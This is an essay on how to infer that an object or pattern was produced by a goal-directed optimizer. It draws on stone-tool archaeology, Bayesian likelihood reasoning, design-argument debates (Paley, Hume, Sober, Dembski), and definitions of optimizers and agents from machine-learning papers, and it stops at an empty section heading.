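# Inferring That an Observed Effect Was Produced by a Goal-Directed Optimizer

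## What is being inferred, and from what

Inferring an optimizer from an effect means starting with an object or pattern and asking whether some process was pushing towards it. An optimizer here is any process, with or without a mind, that moves outcomes towards a small set of states that rank high on some ordering, such as sharpness, roundness or the ability to hold water. Archaeologists make this inference whenever they decide that a stone is a tool. Philosophers have studied the logic of the inference, and some computer scientists have tried to define optimization and agency precisely enough to measure them.

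A palm-sized flint from a gravel bed has a chipped, sharp edge. Four competing kinds of explanation could account for it.

1. A physical process shaped it. Rivers knock stones together and changes of temperature split them. Physical processes also sort: a current carries small stones further than large ones, so a patch of evenly sized cobbles does not need anyone to have picked them out. A naturally broken stone that resembles a tool is a geofact.
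2. Unguided selection left it behind. Stones break in many ways, the weak shapes crumble, and the survivors have a toughness in common that nothing was seeking. With stones this filter is feeble. Among living things, where the survivors also reproduce, it has produced eyes and wings.
3. It is a by-product of activity with another aim. Somebody wanted a different flake and this was the waste, or somebody used the stone to pound something and the edge chipped along the way.
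4. Somebody struck the flint in order to get that edge.

Only the last gives an artifact in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* lists three conditions in the standard philosophical definition: a maker produced the thing intentionally, modified some material to do so, and had a purpose for the result. Wood shavings don't qualify because the carver did not mean to produce them, nor does a stick thrown for a dog, because nobody modified it. Archaeologists usually use a broader definition. They consider a discarded flint chip as important as the scraper it came from, because the chips show how the knapper worked (knapping is striking or pressing stone so that it breaks in a controlled way). The boundary is blurred in any case, because a plain stone used as a hammer soon wears into a ball, and it is hard to say which blow made it a modified object.

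These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as at Lagar Velho, a rockshelter under a limestone cliff in Portugal that people used about 29,000 years ago. *Refits, cobbles, and fire* (Alonso-Fernández, Vaquero and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,848 stones from the site. Nearly nine in ten were cobbles or pieces of cobble, and 124 of those had scars where a blow had removed a flake, usually just one. They had none of the pits and cracks that hammerstones normally carry, which counts against people having chipped them by accident while hammering. Knapping waste was also scarce, though it usually litters places where people tested cobbles for quality. The third possibility is that cobbles fell from the old river deposits on top of the cliff and hit the ones below. The cobbles lay thickest under the drip line of the overhang, and a lower layer with no trace of people held 56 similar cobbles, flake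 scars included. The team concluded that rockfall was the simplest explanation for most of the scars, but allowed that people may have struck some of the cobbles.

Archaeologists call this equifinality, meaning that different processes produce the same result. It affects whole collections as well as single stones. No intact cobble in the shelter weighed more than 700 grams, though every spot the team sampled nearby had boulders over a kilogram. This difference suggests that people chose stones they could carry, but Alonso-Fernández and colleagues point out that water and gravity also sort stones by size.

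The layer without people gave that argument a baseline, the distribution of outcomes to expect if no optimizer of the suspected kind were at work. Scarred cobbles turn up in that layer too, so finding them in the layer above is weak evidence of a knapper.

### The comparison in odds

Equifinality does not make the inference hopeless. It means that the question has to be comparative: how much more often would a maker leave this trace than the rival processes would? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis of making and a hypothesis of natural breakage,

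**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the probability that somebody made the object divided by the probability that natural breakage produced it, as judged before anyone examined the trace. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the trace if somebody made the object, divided by its probability if natural breakage produced it. Working with ratios removes the need to estimate the overall probability of finding such a trace, which is usually impossible.

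Suppose, using invented figures, that a gravel contains one stone worked by a person for every 1,000 broken naturally, so the prior odds that a stone was worked are 1 to 1,000. The flint has a bulb of percussion, the swelling on a flake just below the point where force entered, and bulbs are 50 times as common on worked stones as on natural ones. The odds that the flint was worked become 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1/21, about 5%. Even with the bulb, the flint is very unlikely to have been worked, because worked stones are so rare in this gravel.

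The stone's colour is a different sort of trace. The gravel contains no flint of this colour, and the nearest source is some kilometres away. If this is also 50 times more likely when a person was involved, and is unrelated to how the stone broke, the odds are multiplied by 50 again to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%.

| Evidence counted | Odds, made to natural | Probability that someone made it |
|---|---|---|
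| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Bulb | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Bulb and foreign flint, independent | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Bulb and a second mark of the same blow | about 1 to 19 | 5% |

Even careful people get the last row wrong. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traces are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that, given who or what broke the stone, one trace does not make the other more likely. Suppose the second trace is a clear platform, the surface that received the blow. Taken alone, it might also be 50 times more common on worked stones. But a natural blow hard enough to raise a bulb will generally leave a platform too. If 95% of worked stones with a bulb and 90% of natural stones with a bulb also have a clear platform, the extra ratio is 95/90, or 1.06, and the probability barely changes.

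The flakes at Lagar Velho present this problem. One cobble landing on another can detach a flake with a platform, a distinct point of impact, a bulb, and the inner and outer faces that textbooks describe. A checklist would count five marks, though a single collision produced them all. Alonso-Fernández and colleagues therefore put more confidence in pieces that fit back together into runs of flakes struck one after another from the same platform, and in pieces of stone that the surrounding deposits lack, chiefly flint. Counting only these cuts the apparent human contribution from some 200 pieces to 45. They argue that the rest call for judgment "in a probabilistic way", with rockfall more probable for a flake covered in the cobble's natural rind, and human work more likely for flakes with less rind and more scars from earlier flakes.

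Priors are usually vague, so it is more honest to carry a range through the calculation than to pick a single number. If the prior odds of making lay anywhere between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000, the bulb and the foreign flint together would give a probability of making anywhere from 96% down to 20%. The conclusion also depends on which rival hypotheses are considered, because in the odds form of the rule, the odds against a hypothesis are the sum of the odds in favour of each rival over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic warns that an explanation nobody has thought of may do better than all those on the list.

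For example, if the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the stone was made, the odds against are 0.4 to 1. Someone then notices that the gravel lies below a cliff capped with a deposit containing the same flint. If rockfall starts out as plausible as making, and would produce the bulb and the foreign flint together half as often as a maker would, it adds 0.5 to the odds against making. The total rises to 0.9, and the probability that the stone was made drops from 71% to 53%, even though the stone itself is unchanged.

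### What has to be known besides the object

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is how often natural processes produce the trace, and intuition is a poor guide to it. In a dry river valley in Oman, the archaeologist Metin Eren saw thousands of sharp flakes, all made by moving water and changing temperature. Researchers had assumed that such flakes were rare in nature, according to the University of Cambridge's *New origin proposed for humanity's first stone technology*. In the worked example, if natural bulbs were ten times as common as supposed, the ratio of 50 would fall to 5, and the probability for the flint with both traces would fall from 71% to 20%. A mistake of this kind led capable observers to accept eoliths, which are crudely chipped stones, as the earliest human tools for a long time.

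The numerator depends on what a maker would have done, which gets too little attention. Knowing that a person could have made an object doesn't establish how likely a person was to make it. The hypotheses about hammering and testing at Lagar Velho were useful because they led to specific predictions (pits and cracks, heaps of waste) that failed. The knappers' work there is harder to identify because their methods were so simple. They often struck the natural surface of a cobble directly and stopped after a few flakes, so their first products look much like those of a rockfall. A maker with elaborate habits is easier to detect than a casual one. If nothing is known about the suspected maker, estimating the numerator is close to guesswork.

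The strength of the evidence also depends on how the object was found, including how many others were examined. Suppose 1% of natural stones show one tool-like mark and 1% show another, independently, so that one in 10,000 shows both. A collector goes through 10,000 stones and keeps the best. Even if no human was ever there, the chance of finding at least one stone with both marks is about 63%. The find therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.63, roughly 1.6, as evidence that anyone made stone tools there. Someone who saw only the stone might have put the ratio in the thousands. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, notes that most philosophers accept some form of the requirement of total evidence, under which one reasons from everything one knows, often including how the evidence was collected, but that they disagree about how to apply it.

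*Comparative methods for distinguishing flakes from geofacts* (2014), an archaeological study of two possible artifacts from a mammoth site, identifies small numbers of flake-like pieces and very old finds as especially difficult cases. Small numbers are difficult because two pieces provide few independent traces to combine, and very old finds are difficult because the prior odds that any toolmaker was present may be tiny.

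### Optimized, optimized by an agent, and an optimizer

The conclusion that the flint is an artifact combines two claims about its history: that a process pushed the stone towards a sharp edge, and that the process was the work of an agent. An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by a goal it pursues, given what it can observe, an idea with roots in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". The first claim can be true without the second. Natural selection, for example, pushes organisms towards forms that survive and reproduce, but it is not the work of an agent. Measures such as optimization power, which expresses in bits how small a share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, can help determine whether there was a push, but not what produced it.

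The further claim that the object is itself an optimizer needs separate evidence. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap is good at keeping water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer searched among possible tools. The paper draws the same contrast within biology. Evolution selected both plants and humans, but most plants simply carry out routines that selection has fixed, while human brains also run their own searches and produce things, such as computers, that have no precedent in evolution.

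Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more narrowly than the definition given at the outset. They require an internal search guided by an objective that the system explicitly represents. This generally excludes a growing plant, which can count as an optimizer under the wider definition because growth moves it towards a small set of forms. The narrower definition also usefully excludes trivial cases. Anything, even a brick, can be described as perfectly achieving the aim of behaving exactly as it does, but Hubinger and colleagues observe that knowing this about a brick is useless.

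*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines goal-directedness in terms of behaviour. A system is goal-directed if it would act differently when a different action was needed to reach the same end. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe is only "accidentally optimal" for stopping the water, since it would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider.

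A thermostat by itself is not an agent under this definition. If its heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and make the room colder still. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a flint scraper does not adapt, but the knapper would have struck it differently if hides had called for a notched edge instead of a straight one. An archaeologist who calls the stone a tool is asserting that its edge depends on the job in this way.

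## Why improbability alone does not show a designer

Long before archaeologists had to sort worked flints from naturally broken ones, philosophers argued over whether living things, or the universe as a whole, had a designer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* gives the usual form of the argument: the world has some observable feature, that feature is strong evidence of purpose, and so a designer is the best or most probable explanation of it. An archaeologist makes the same inference when treating a chipped edge as strong evidence of purpose.

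### The watch and the house

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a stone on a heath. If someone asked how it got there, he could answer that it might have lain there forever, but he thought that answer would be inadequate for a watch. A watch's wheels and springs work together to move the hands at a steady rate, and it would not keep time if its parts were shaped or arranged differently. Paley concluded that the watch had a maker, and that the eye, whose parts also work together, had a maker too.

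The contrast cannot rest on improbability, because the stone's exact shape, down to the last dent, would also almost never occur twice.

Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) raised the best-known objection. Its sceptic, Philo, agrees that a house proves a builder, because in our experience that kind of effect comes from that kind of cause. He argues that order is evidence of design only so far as experience has connected the two. We know from experience that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, and that stone and mortar never form a house without an architect, but we have no comparable experience of how worlds begin.

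Philo also thinks that an analogy weakens as the cases grow less alike. If we have seen blood circulate in some people, we are sure that it circulates in others. If we had seen it circulate only in frogs and fishes, we would have a strong presumption, but not certainty, that it circulates in humans. People who inferred from the circulation of blood that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. Cleanthes, who defends the design argument, replies that the same objection would have ruled out Copernicus's theory that the earth moves, since nobody had seen other earths move. Philo answers that we have seen them, because the moon and the planets are other earths.

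Paley insisted that the inference to a designer would be no weaker if we had never seen anyone make a watch. That is plausible for someone who has seen metalwork, gears or people building things. It is much less clear that the inference would hold for someone with no such experience, and Hume thought we were in that situation with the universe.

### What a designer would be expected to do

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in "The Design Argument" and in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), treats Paley's reasoning as a comparison of likelihoods, the quantities whose ratio appears in the odds form of Bayes' rule. On this reading, the argument depends on how well design and its rivals predict the eye's features, not on how closely an eye resembles a watch overall. This avoids Hume's complaint about weak analogies, but it creates a new problem, because someone has to say how probable the features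 are given a designer.

The hypothesis that a designer made the eye does not by itself settle how probable the eye's features are. If the designer wanted animals to see as well as possible and could build anything, we would expect a lens that focuses light and be surprised by a blind spot. With other aims or more limited powers, the probabilities change. Sober requires that assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities have support independent of the object they are meant to explain. Assuming that the designer wanted exactly the eye we have makes the eye certain, but it does not help the case for design, because a defender of chance could equally assume a chance process that yields exactly this eye.

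Brigandt's *Critical Notice* of Sober's book identifies two general principles behind this. A theory can be meaningfully tested only against at least one rival theory, and a method of inference is legitimate only if certain empirical assumptions hold.

A natural reply is that we recognise artifacts without knowing what they were for. Museums in north-western Europe hold Roman dodecahedra, hollow bronze objects with twelve five-sided faces, a round hole in each face and a knob at every corner. Their purpose is unknown, but nobody doubts that people made them. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, defends intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. His Metanexus article *Another Way to Detect Design?* makes a similar argument, quoting a footnote in which Sober accepts that archaeologists sometimes find tools of unknown function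 and still reasonably call them tools. Dembski concludes that we can reliably infer design without knowing the designer's characteristics or being able to assess what the designer is likely to do.

The dodecahedra show that we can infer design without knowing an object's purpose, but not that we can do so without knowing anything about its makers. We know that people lived where the dodecahedra turn up, alloyed copper with tin, and cast the metal into many small, intricate objects. Suppose only one Roman bronze in a million would have a shape like this. The numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the object given human makers, is then small, but no known natural process casts hollow bronzes, so the ratio is still enormous. Not knowing the purpose matters more with a chipped flint, because natural processes also chip flint and the denominator is therefore not negligible. Only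 an object whose makers we knew nothing about could support Dembski's conclusion.

### One run of coin tosses

Coin tosses make it easier to separate improbability from evidence of design because the probabilities for a fair coin are known exactly. *Specification* (Dembski, 2005) gives the result of 100 tosses, which begins 11000011010110001101, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The probability of a fair coin producing this exact sequence is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Every other sequence of 100 tosses, including 100 heads, has the same probability. Low probability alone therefore cannot show that someone arranged the result, since any 100 tosses of a fair coin produce a sequence this improbable.

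Suppose someone proposes that a trickster controlled the coin and wanted exactly this sequence. The result is certain on that hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in its favour over a fair coin is about 10³⁰. But before the tosses there was no more reason to suspect that a trickster would want this sequence than any other, so the prior probability of a trickster has to be divided equally among 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. This division exactly cancels the likelihood ratio, and the odds that there was a trickster of some kind are the same as they were before the first toss.

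Smaller patterns have the same weakness when people choose them afterwards. Tosses 20 to 26 in Dembski's run all came up heads. The chance that seven tosses named in advance would all be heads is 1 in 128, but the chance that 100 tosses contain a streak of at least seven heads or seven tails somewhere is about 54%. If there had been no streak, someone could have looked for a pattern in the alternations, the symmetries or the share of heads. Metanexus compares choosing a pattern afterwards to painting a target around an arrow that has already landed.

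An improbable result can justify suspicion when it matches a pattern fixed beforehand. Dembski imagines a friend who borrows the coin and reports the next day that they tossed the same sequence of 100 as you did. You would rightly suspect a trick, even though the sequence was just as improbable when you tossed it.

Some patterns that people notice only afterwards are also convincing. Another of Dembski's sequences begins 0100011011000001010011 and looks random, with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails and a streak of seven tails. Splitting it into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on shows that it is a list of binary numbers in order. Nobody would believe that a fair coin had produced it. Codebreakers also find the key after intercepting the message, and are still sure that the message was no accident.

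These cases differ from the streak of heads because few sequences have short descriptions. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff independently proposed measuring the randomness of a sequence by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ programs of 50 binary digits or fewer, and each generates at most one sequence, so less than one in 500 trillion of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences can have a program that short. Someone who accepts only very short descriptions therefore cannot find one to fit whatever sequence turns up.

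This is a good reason to doubt the fair coin, but it does not yet point to a designer. A hundred heads has a shorter description than the binary list, and a two-headed coin would produce it every time. A salt crystal also has a short description, because its atoms repeat in a regular order.

### Dembski's filter

Dembski's *The Design Inference* (1998) tries to get from such patterns to a designer by elimination. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), set out the procedure, which Dembski calls the explanatory filter:

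1. If the event is highly probable, attribute it to regularity, meaning something like a natural law.
2. Otherwise consider chance. Keep chance as the explanation unless it makes the event sufficiently improbable and the event is "specified", meaning that it fits a pattern given independently of it.
3. If regularity and chance have both failed, accept design.

The main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who decided which party came first on the ballot, which is an advantage. Caputo claimed to have drawn lots fairly, but he listed the Democrats first 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, the exact sequence had a probability of about 1 in 2 trillion, but the relevant figure for Dembski is the probability of at least 40 Democratic firsts in any order, about 1 in 50 billion. Fitelson and colleagues report that the judges found against Caputo, but Metanexus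 corrects this, saying that the court did not conclude that there had been cheating and only suggested safeguards for later draws.

The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), which Dembski wrote with Winston Ewert, makes a specification simply a pattern with a short description. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, combines this with improbability in a single measure:

**specified complexity = −log₂ P(E) − K(E)**

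P(E) is the probability of the event under the chance hypothesis, and K(E) is the length, in bits, of the shortest description that identifies the event. The first term, −log₂ P(E), converts the probability into bits, so 1 in 1,024 becomes 10 bits.

Any particular list of ten party guests' birthdays has a probability of about 1 in 42 trillion trillion, or 85 bits. Most lists can only be described by giving the birthdays one by one, which also takes about 85 bits. If all ten guests were born on New Year's Day, one short phrase describes the list. Suppose that phrase takes 40 bits. The specified complexity is then 45 bits, and Dembski's mathematics shows that the probability of getting any event that scores at least 45 bits by chance is no more than 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. This improves on raw improbability because it allows for all the other striking patterns that might have turned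 up.

It still depends on choosing the right P. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026), from the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, objects that the probability distribution in such arguments is arbitrary and unrelated to the chance that natural selection would produce the result. A short description also has nothing to do with fitness. A whale that grew to look exactly like a sequoia would score very highly but would not survive. The blog's earlier review, *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024), notes that the new definition no longer connects specification to how well something functions.

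Stones raise the same difficulty. "A sharp flint flake" is a short description, so if P is the probability that grains of silica would come together at random in that shape, any flake has a vast specified complexity. If P accounts for cobbles colliding in a river, the formula's first term may shrink to almost nothing. The formula does not specify which baseline to use, and under the first baseline all the flakes in Oman's dry valley would count as designed.

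### Can design win by elimination?

Fitelson and colleagues object to the filter mainly because it tests chance against what chance predicts, without considering what design predicts. They think the evidence in the Caputo case does favour cheating, because a clerk who wanted to help the Democrats would be expected to list them first all or nearly all the time. If such a clerk listed them first 95% of the time (an invented figure), independently in each election, the sequence Caputo produced would be about 14 billion times more probable than with fair draws. This comparison needs no rule about how improbable an event must be before chance is ruled out.

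Dembski's rule is to reject chance as the explanation of an outcome if, among all the events of that kind that ever occur, the probability of getting the outcome at least once by chance is below a half. Fitelson and colleagues apply it to a lottery with 10,000 tickets, which Jones wins with a single ticket. If only one such lottery had ever been held, we would have to conclude that the draw was not fair merely because Jones won. With about 7,000 such lotteries, the probability passes a half, and we would have to keep chance as the explanation even if we had good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin rigged the draw. The rule gives the wrong result in both cases because it ignores how well the alternative explains the win.

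The first step has a similar fault, because anyone who judged by rarity alone would reject regularity even when a law correctly explains the event. A comet's return is rare, for example, but Newtonian mechanics predicts it.

Sometimes every available hypothesis makes the evidence improbable. Fitelson and colleagues describe an urn that someone has filled from one of two buckets, so that either 10% or 1% of its balls are green. Seven of ten balls drawn are green. This draw is very unlikely under both hypotheses, yet one of them has to be true, and the draw is about 7.5 million times more probable if 10% of the balls are green.

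Dembski answers in Metanexus with a different pair of urns. One is half white and the other 70% white, and a thousand draws with replacement all come up white. The probability of this result is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for the first urn and 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ for the second. The likelihoods overwhelmingly favour the second urn, but Dembski says the sensible conclusion is that nobody sampled either urn at random. On his view, we can reject a hypothesis without first proposing an alternative, just as we can reject the idea that the moon is made of cheese without proposing another material.

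Dembski's conclusion is right, but reaching it does not require a filter. Suppose that before the draws you put the odds that somebody was picking out white balls on purpose at only one in a billion. Because that hypothesis makes a thousand whites practically certain, it easily becomes more probable afterward than either kind of random draw. If nobody had thought of it, the tiny probabilities of a thousand whites under random drawing would have been a good reason to look for another explanation, but they would not have shown what it was.

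Another of Dembski's examples also undermines his argument. If someone throws a fair die six million times, the most probable tally is exactly a million of each face, and its probability is only about 2.5 in 10¹⁷. *Specification* treats this result as grounds for rejecting chance. Low probability cannot be the reason, since every other tally is even less probable. An exactly even count is suspicious because someone inventing the data might well write it down. The statistician Ronald Fisher similarly suspected Gregor Mendel's pea results because they fitted Mendel's theory too closely, and he blamed a gardening assistant.

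Dembski also argues that the critics rely on a specification of their own without acknowledging it. People observe one particular sequence, not "at least 40 Democrats out of 41", and then have to decide which larger set of sequences to group it with. Metanexus claims that a likelihood theorist has no account of how to make that choice. In this case, however, the comparison uses the exact sequence, which gives the figure of 14 billion. Using "at least 40" instead would give about 20 billion. The hypothesis about the clerk is what has to be independent of the ballots, and it is, because Caputo's party and the value of first place were already known.

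The complaint that likelihoods for design are often guesses is harder to dismiss. Sober has compared intelligent design with random physical processes as explanations of living things without assigning numbers to either, and Dembski calls this sort of analysis "rank subjectivism". The charge is fair when the assumptions about the designer have no support, but then the evidence cannot be weighed, and ruling out the other explanations does not change that. It is also not clear that anyone could rule them all out, since Dembski's filter requires rejecting every possible chance explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Fitelson and colleagues point out that this requirement would disqualify Paley, who compared a watchmaker with only one specific alternative.

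Dembski's deepest objection is that designers are inventors, whose work nobody can predict from what earlier designers did. If that were completely true, no sequence of 100 coin tosses could be evidence of a designer, because a designer equally likely to want any of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences gives each one the same probability as a fair coin does. But inventors are only partly unpredictable. Although few people foresaw the watch, anyone could have predicted that people would keep making devices that were useful to them.

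Metanexus then asks how experience could ever have taught us to recognise design. To learn what arrowheads look like, we would have had to know that the people chipping them were acting deliberately. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid similarly observed that nobody has ever seen wisdom itself. Although nobody observes an intention directly, we can talk to a knapper, see whether they correct for a bad blow, or ask for a blunt edge and see whether the hammering changes. That last test is close to the definition of goal-directedness in *Discovering Agents*. We can't do any of this with a designer known only from the object in dispute.

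### What archaeologists have to go on

Before archaeologists pick up a stone, they know that its possible makers, people, have hands of a certain size and strength, need to cut things, and tend to carry good stone to where they want it. These are the assumptions about aims and abilities that Sober asks for. The evidence for them comes from living people, skeletons and other sites, so it does not depend on the stone in question. Archaeologists also know the material, because they can examine, weigh and break flint from the same source.

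A researcher can strike a thousand cobbles by hand, tumble another thousand in water, and estimate the likelihood ratio by counting how often a given mark appears in each group. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the experiment matches the conditions in the ancient gravel, but others can check it and improve on it. We can't estimate the ratio this way for the universe, because we have only one case and nobody has watched another universe begin, with or without a designer.

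The archaeologist's advantage is smaller for very old stones. Their makers may have belonged to a species with different hands and unknown habits, so a modern knapper is a less reliable guide to what they would have done.

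## How stone breaks, and the marks that point to a knapper

Flint breaks in the same way under a modern hammer, an ancient one or a falling rock. An archaeologist can therefore work out from a broken surface where the blow landed and which way the crack ran, but no feature of a single break is unique to knapping. Better evidence of a knapper comes from how one break relates to the next, what else is in the deposit, and where the stones lay.

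### From blow to flake

Flint, obsidian and other fine-grained rocks have no internal layers along which they split more easily. A sharp blow breaks them in stages, along curved surfaces that look like the inside of a shell, so this is called conchoidal fracture.

1. A hammerstone hits the platform of the core, the block that the knapper is working, a little way in from the edge. The blow compresses the stone beneath it and opens a small ring-shaped crack around the point of contact.
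2. The crack spreads downwards and outwards as a cone, much as it does when a pellet hits a window. Physicists call this a Hertzian cone. Because the blow landed near an edge, only part of the cone fits inside the stone.
3. The crack bends and runs down behind the outer face of the core. The part of the cone that comes away with the flake forms the bulb of percussion.
4. Small changes in the crack's direction leave ripples centred on the point of impact, and fine fissures radiate from the same point. Often a small chip also flies off the bulb and leaves a bulbar scar.
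5. The crack reaches the outer face and the flake comes free. A crack that arrives at a shallow angle gives the flake a thin, sharp end. One that turns abruptly leaves a blunt step or a rounded hinge.

The core keeps a scar that mirrors the inner face of the flake, with a hollow where the bulb was. If the knapper strikes again beside that scar, the next flake carries part of it away on its outer face. A flake therefore has marks from the blow that detached it on its inner face and scars from earlier blows on its outer face.

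A blow frees a flake only if the crack reaches the surface of the stone again. Suppose the platform is the top of the core and the outer face is its side. If the edge between them is 60 degrees, the side slopes back underneath the platform, and a crack heading straight down from a point 10 millimetres in from the edge meets the side about 17 millimetres down. At 80 degrees, the crack has to travel 57 millimetres. At 90 degrees it never meets the side, and at larger angles the two move apart. Real cracks curve outwards, so a knapper can still get flakes from a right-angled edge, but with more difficulty. The archaeologist John Speth struck prisms of different shapes, and AcaWiki's *The role of platform angle and core size in hard-hammer percussion flaking* reports that right-angled prisms gave shorter flakes for their width than prisms with 60-degree edges. Knappers look for edges under 90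 degrees and try to maintain them.

### What a single piece can show

In *Making Silent Stones Speak* (1993), Kathy Schick and Nicholas Toth, specialists in early stone tools, list the marks of a struck flake: a conchoidal break, a bulb with a matching hollow on the core, ripples, fine fissures, and an outer face with earlier scars or cortex, the stone's weathered rind. In *Initial Analysis of the Mable Harding Collection*, LaFlam applied this list to stones that Harding, an amateur archaeologist, had gathered near San Diego. Of 1,714 items, 107 passed as possible artifacts. Only 15 of these were flaked, and the other 92 were hammerstones, grinding stones and similar objects. Harding had reported more than 2,000 cores, but LaFlam found one. A student had thrown out part of the collection before LaFlam's analysis, but was trying to remove the natural stones.

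A list of marks is much more useful once someone has counted how often each one occurs on natural stones. In 1991, E. Peacock compared the marks on 50 artifacts from two known archaeological sites with those on 50 geofacts from elsewhere, according to AcaWiki's *Distinguishing between artifacts and geofacts*. Peacock tested eleven marks, and seven of them separated the artifacts from the geofacts.

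| Mark | Why a knapper leaves it | What else can leave it | Separated Peacock's groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent bulb, radial fissures, bulbar scar | A hard hammer hits a small area and starts a clear cone | One cobble falling or rolling onto another | Yes |
| Ripples | The crack changes direction slightly as it runs | Any conchoidal crack | No |
| Platform with several facets | The knapper trims the edge before striking | Repeated knocks on an exposed edge | No |
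| Two or more scars on the outer face, parallel scars, hollow of an earlier bulb | The knapper takes several flakes in turn from one edge | Repeated impacts on a stone wedged in one position | Yes |
| No cortex on the outer face | Earlier flakes have taken it off | Long battering, or breakage of a stone that had already lost its rind | Yes |

Cortex on the platform and uneven weathering of the scars also failed to separate the groups. Weathering can mislead because a person can rework an old broken stone, and a single flood can chip a stone many times. Uneven weathering would otherwise suggest natural breakage, since a knapper usually finishes within minutes while natural knocks may be centuries apart.

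The marks on a flake's outer face are better evidence of a knapper than the bulb, fissures and bulbar scar, which all come from a single blow that could be accidental. A row of parallel scars would take several accidental blows, all hitting the same edge from the same side.

A mark can also separate two groups of 50 fairly easily. Peacock used a chi-square test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce, but judging a stone depends on the size of the likelihood ratio. A mark that appeared on 60% of the artifacts and 40% of the geofacts would pass the test at the usual 5% level with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

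The choice of natural stones matters even more. Ellen and Muthana note that Peacock's geofacts were 50 eoliths from Ash in Kent. Collectors had kept such stones because they looked like tools, so they were not a fair sample of what nature does to flint. They also came from particular gravels, and far more natural pieces might have prominent bulbs under a crumbling cliff, where cobbles strike each other hard.

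Peacock scored disputed flakes from Kirmington in eastern England by combining the general marks with local ones, such as foreign stone, wear from rolling and patterned chipping along the edge. AcaWiki reports that the method classified almost all of them as artifacts. Ellen and Muthana more cautiously say that it made a strong case that artifacts were present. Their conclusion is safer because the parts of the score overlap.

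Flakes that people certainly struck can also fail the test. At Lagar Velho, Alonso-Fernández and colleagues fitted seven flakes and a fragment back onto one quartzite cobble. All eight pieces had cortex, the cobble's natural outer surface, on their platforms, and six also had it on the outer face. Early knapping should produce pieces like these, because the first flake off any cobble includes some of its cortex. A lack of cortex shows that other flakes came off first, but the presence of cortex may only mean that the knapper stopped early.

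The bulb can mislead as well. Kenneth Oakley, whose *Man the Tool-Maker* LaFlam draws on, thought that glaciers and cliff falls gave flakes flatter, more diffuse bulbs than deliberate blows do. But in experiments that Touzé and Rots (2025) review in *When the hammer drops*, antler and other soft hammers also tended to leave diffuse bulbs, while hard stone hammers left pronounced ones. A falling cobble is in effect a hard stone hammer, so it could leave a pronounced bulb too. The review covers 29 studies of how to tell knapping techniques apart. Of the 23 features that at least three studies examined, only six were judged useful by every study that examined them. Touzé and Rots recommend relying on combinations of traces, even for stones already known to be knapped.

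Some natural breaks are easier to tell apart from knapping. Frost can lift a round "pot-lid" off the surface of a stone, and weathering can detach a thin sheet called a spall. LaFlam describes spalls as having no bulb, a hollow inner surface and often a small bump in the middle where they popped off. *Machine learning for stone artifact identification* points out that archaeologists still depend heavily on expert opinion to judge whether a conchoidal flake was knapped, despite many lists of attributes to look for.

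### What the whole collection can show

Archaeologists look for repeated forms, because one stone that resembles a tool could be an accident of nature, but many stones of the same form are harder to attribute to chance. This argument works only if natural processes don't also repeat the form, and they often do, because they act on similar stones in similar ways. For example, a nodule that has split in half has a flat face and a rounded back, with a sharp edge around most of it. Pressure or knocks can then chip a neat row of scars along that edge. LaFlam found many pointed stones in the Harding collection and suspected that cobbles had ground them into shape during floods. At Lagar Velho, the team declined to count even the two flakes with notched or toothed edges as secure artifacts, because falling rocks can produce those edges.

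Fitting pieces back together, or refitting, gives stronger evidence because it recovers the order of the blows. Alonso-Fernández and colleagues spent about 200 hours refitting 257 stones into 102 sets. Only five of the sets were knapping sequences. Seventy were broken cobbles, which are not evidence of knapping because frost or fire could have cracked them where they lay, and 20 were single flakes rejoined to the cobbles they came from.

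In one of the five, someone took four flakes from the natural surface of a cobble and then used the hollow they left as the platform for two more. Two others came off the opposite side. Each new platform gave access to stone that could not be reached from the previous one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cobble has six edges and a falling stone is equally likely to hit any of them. The probability that seven impacts all strike the same edge, whichever edge that is, is 1 in 6⁶, or about 1 in 47,000. The cobble with seven refitted flakes shows this pattern. The probability would be much higher if the cobble had been wedged in the ground with only one edge exposed. A long run of flakes from one edge is therefore good evidence of a knapper, but a sequence in which the core turns between blows is better, because wedging cannot explain it.

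### The Barnes test

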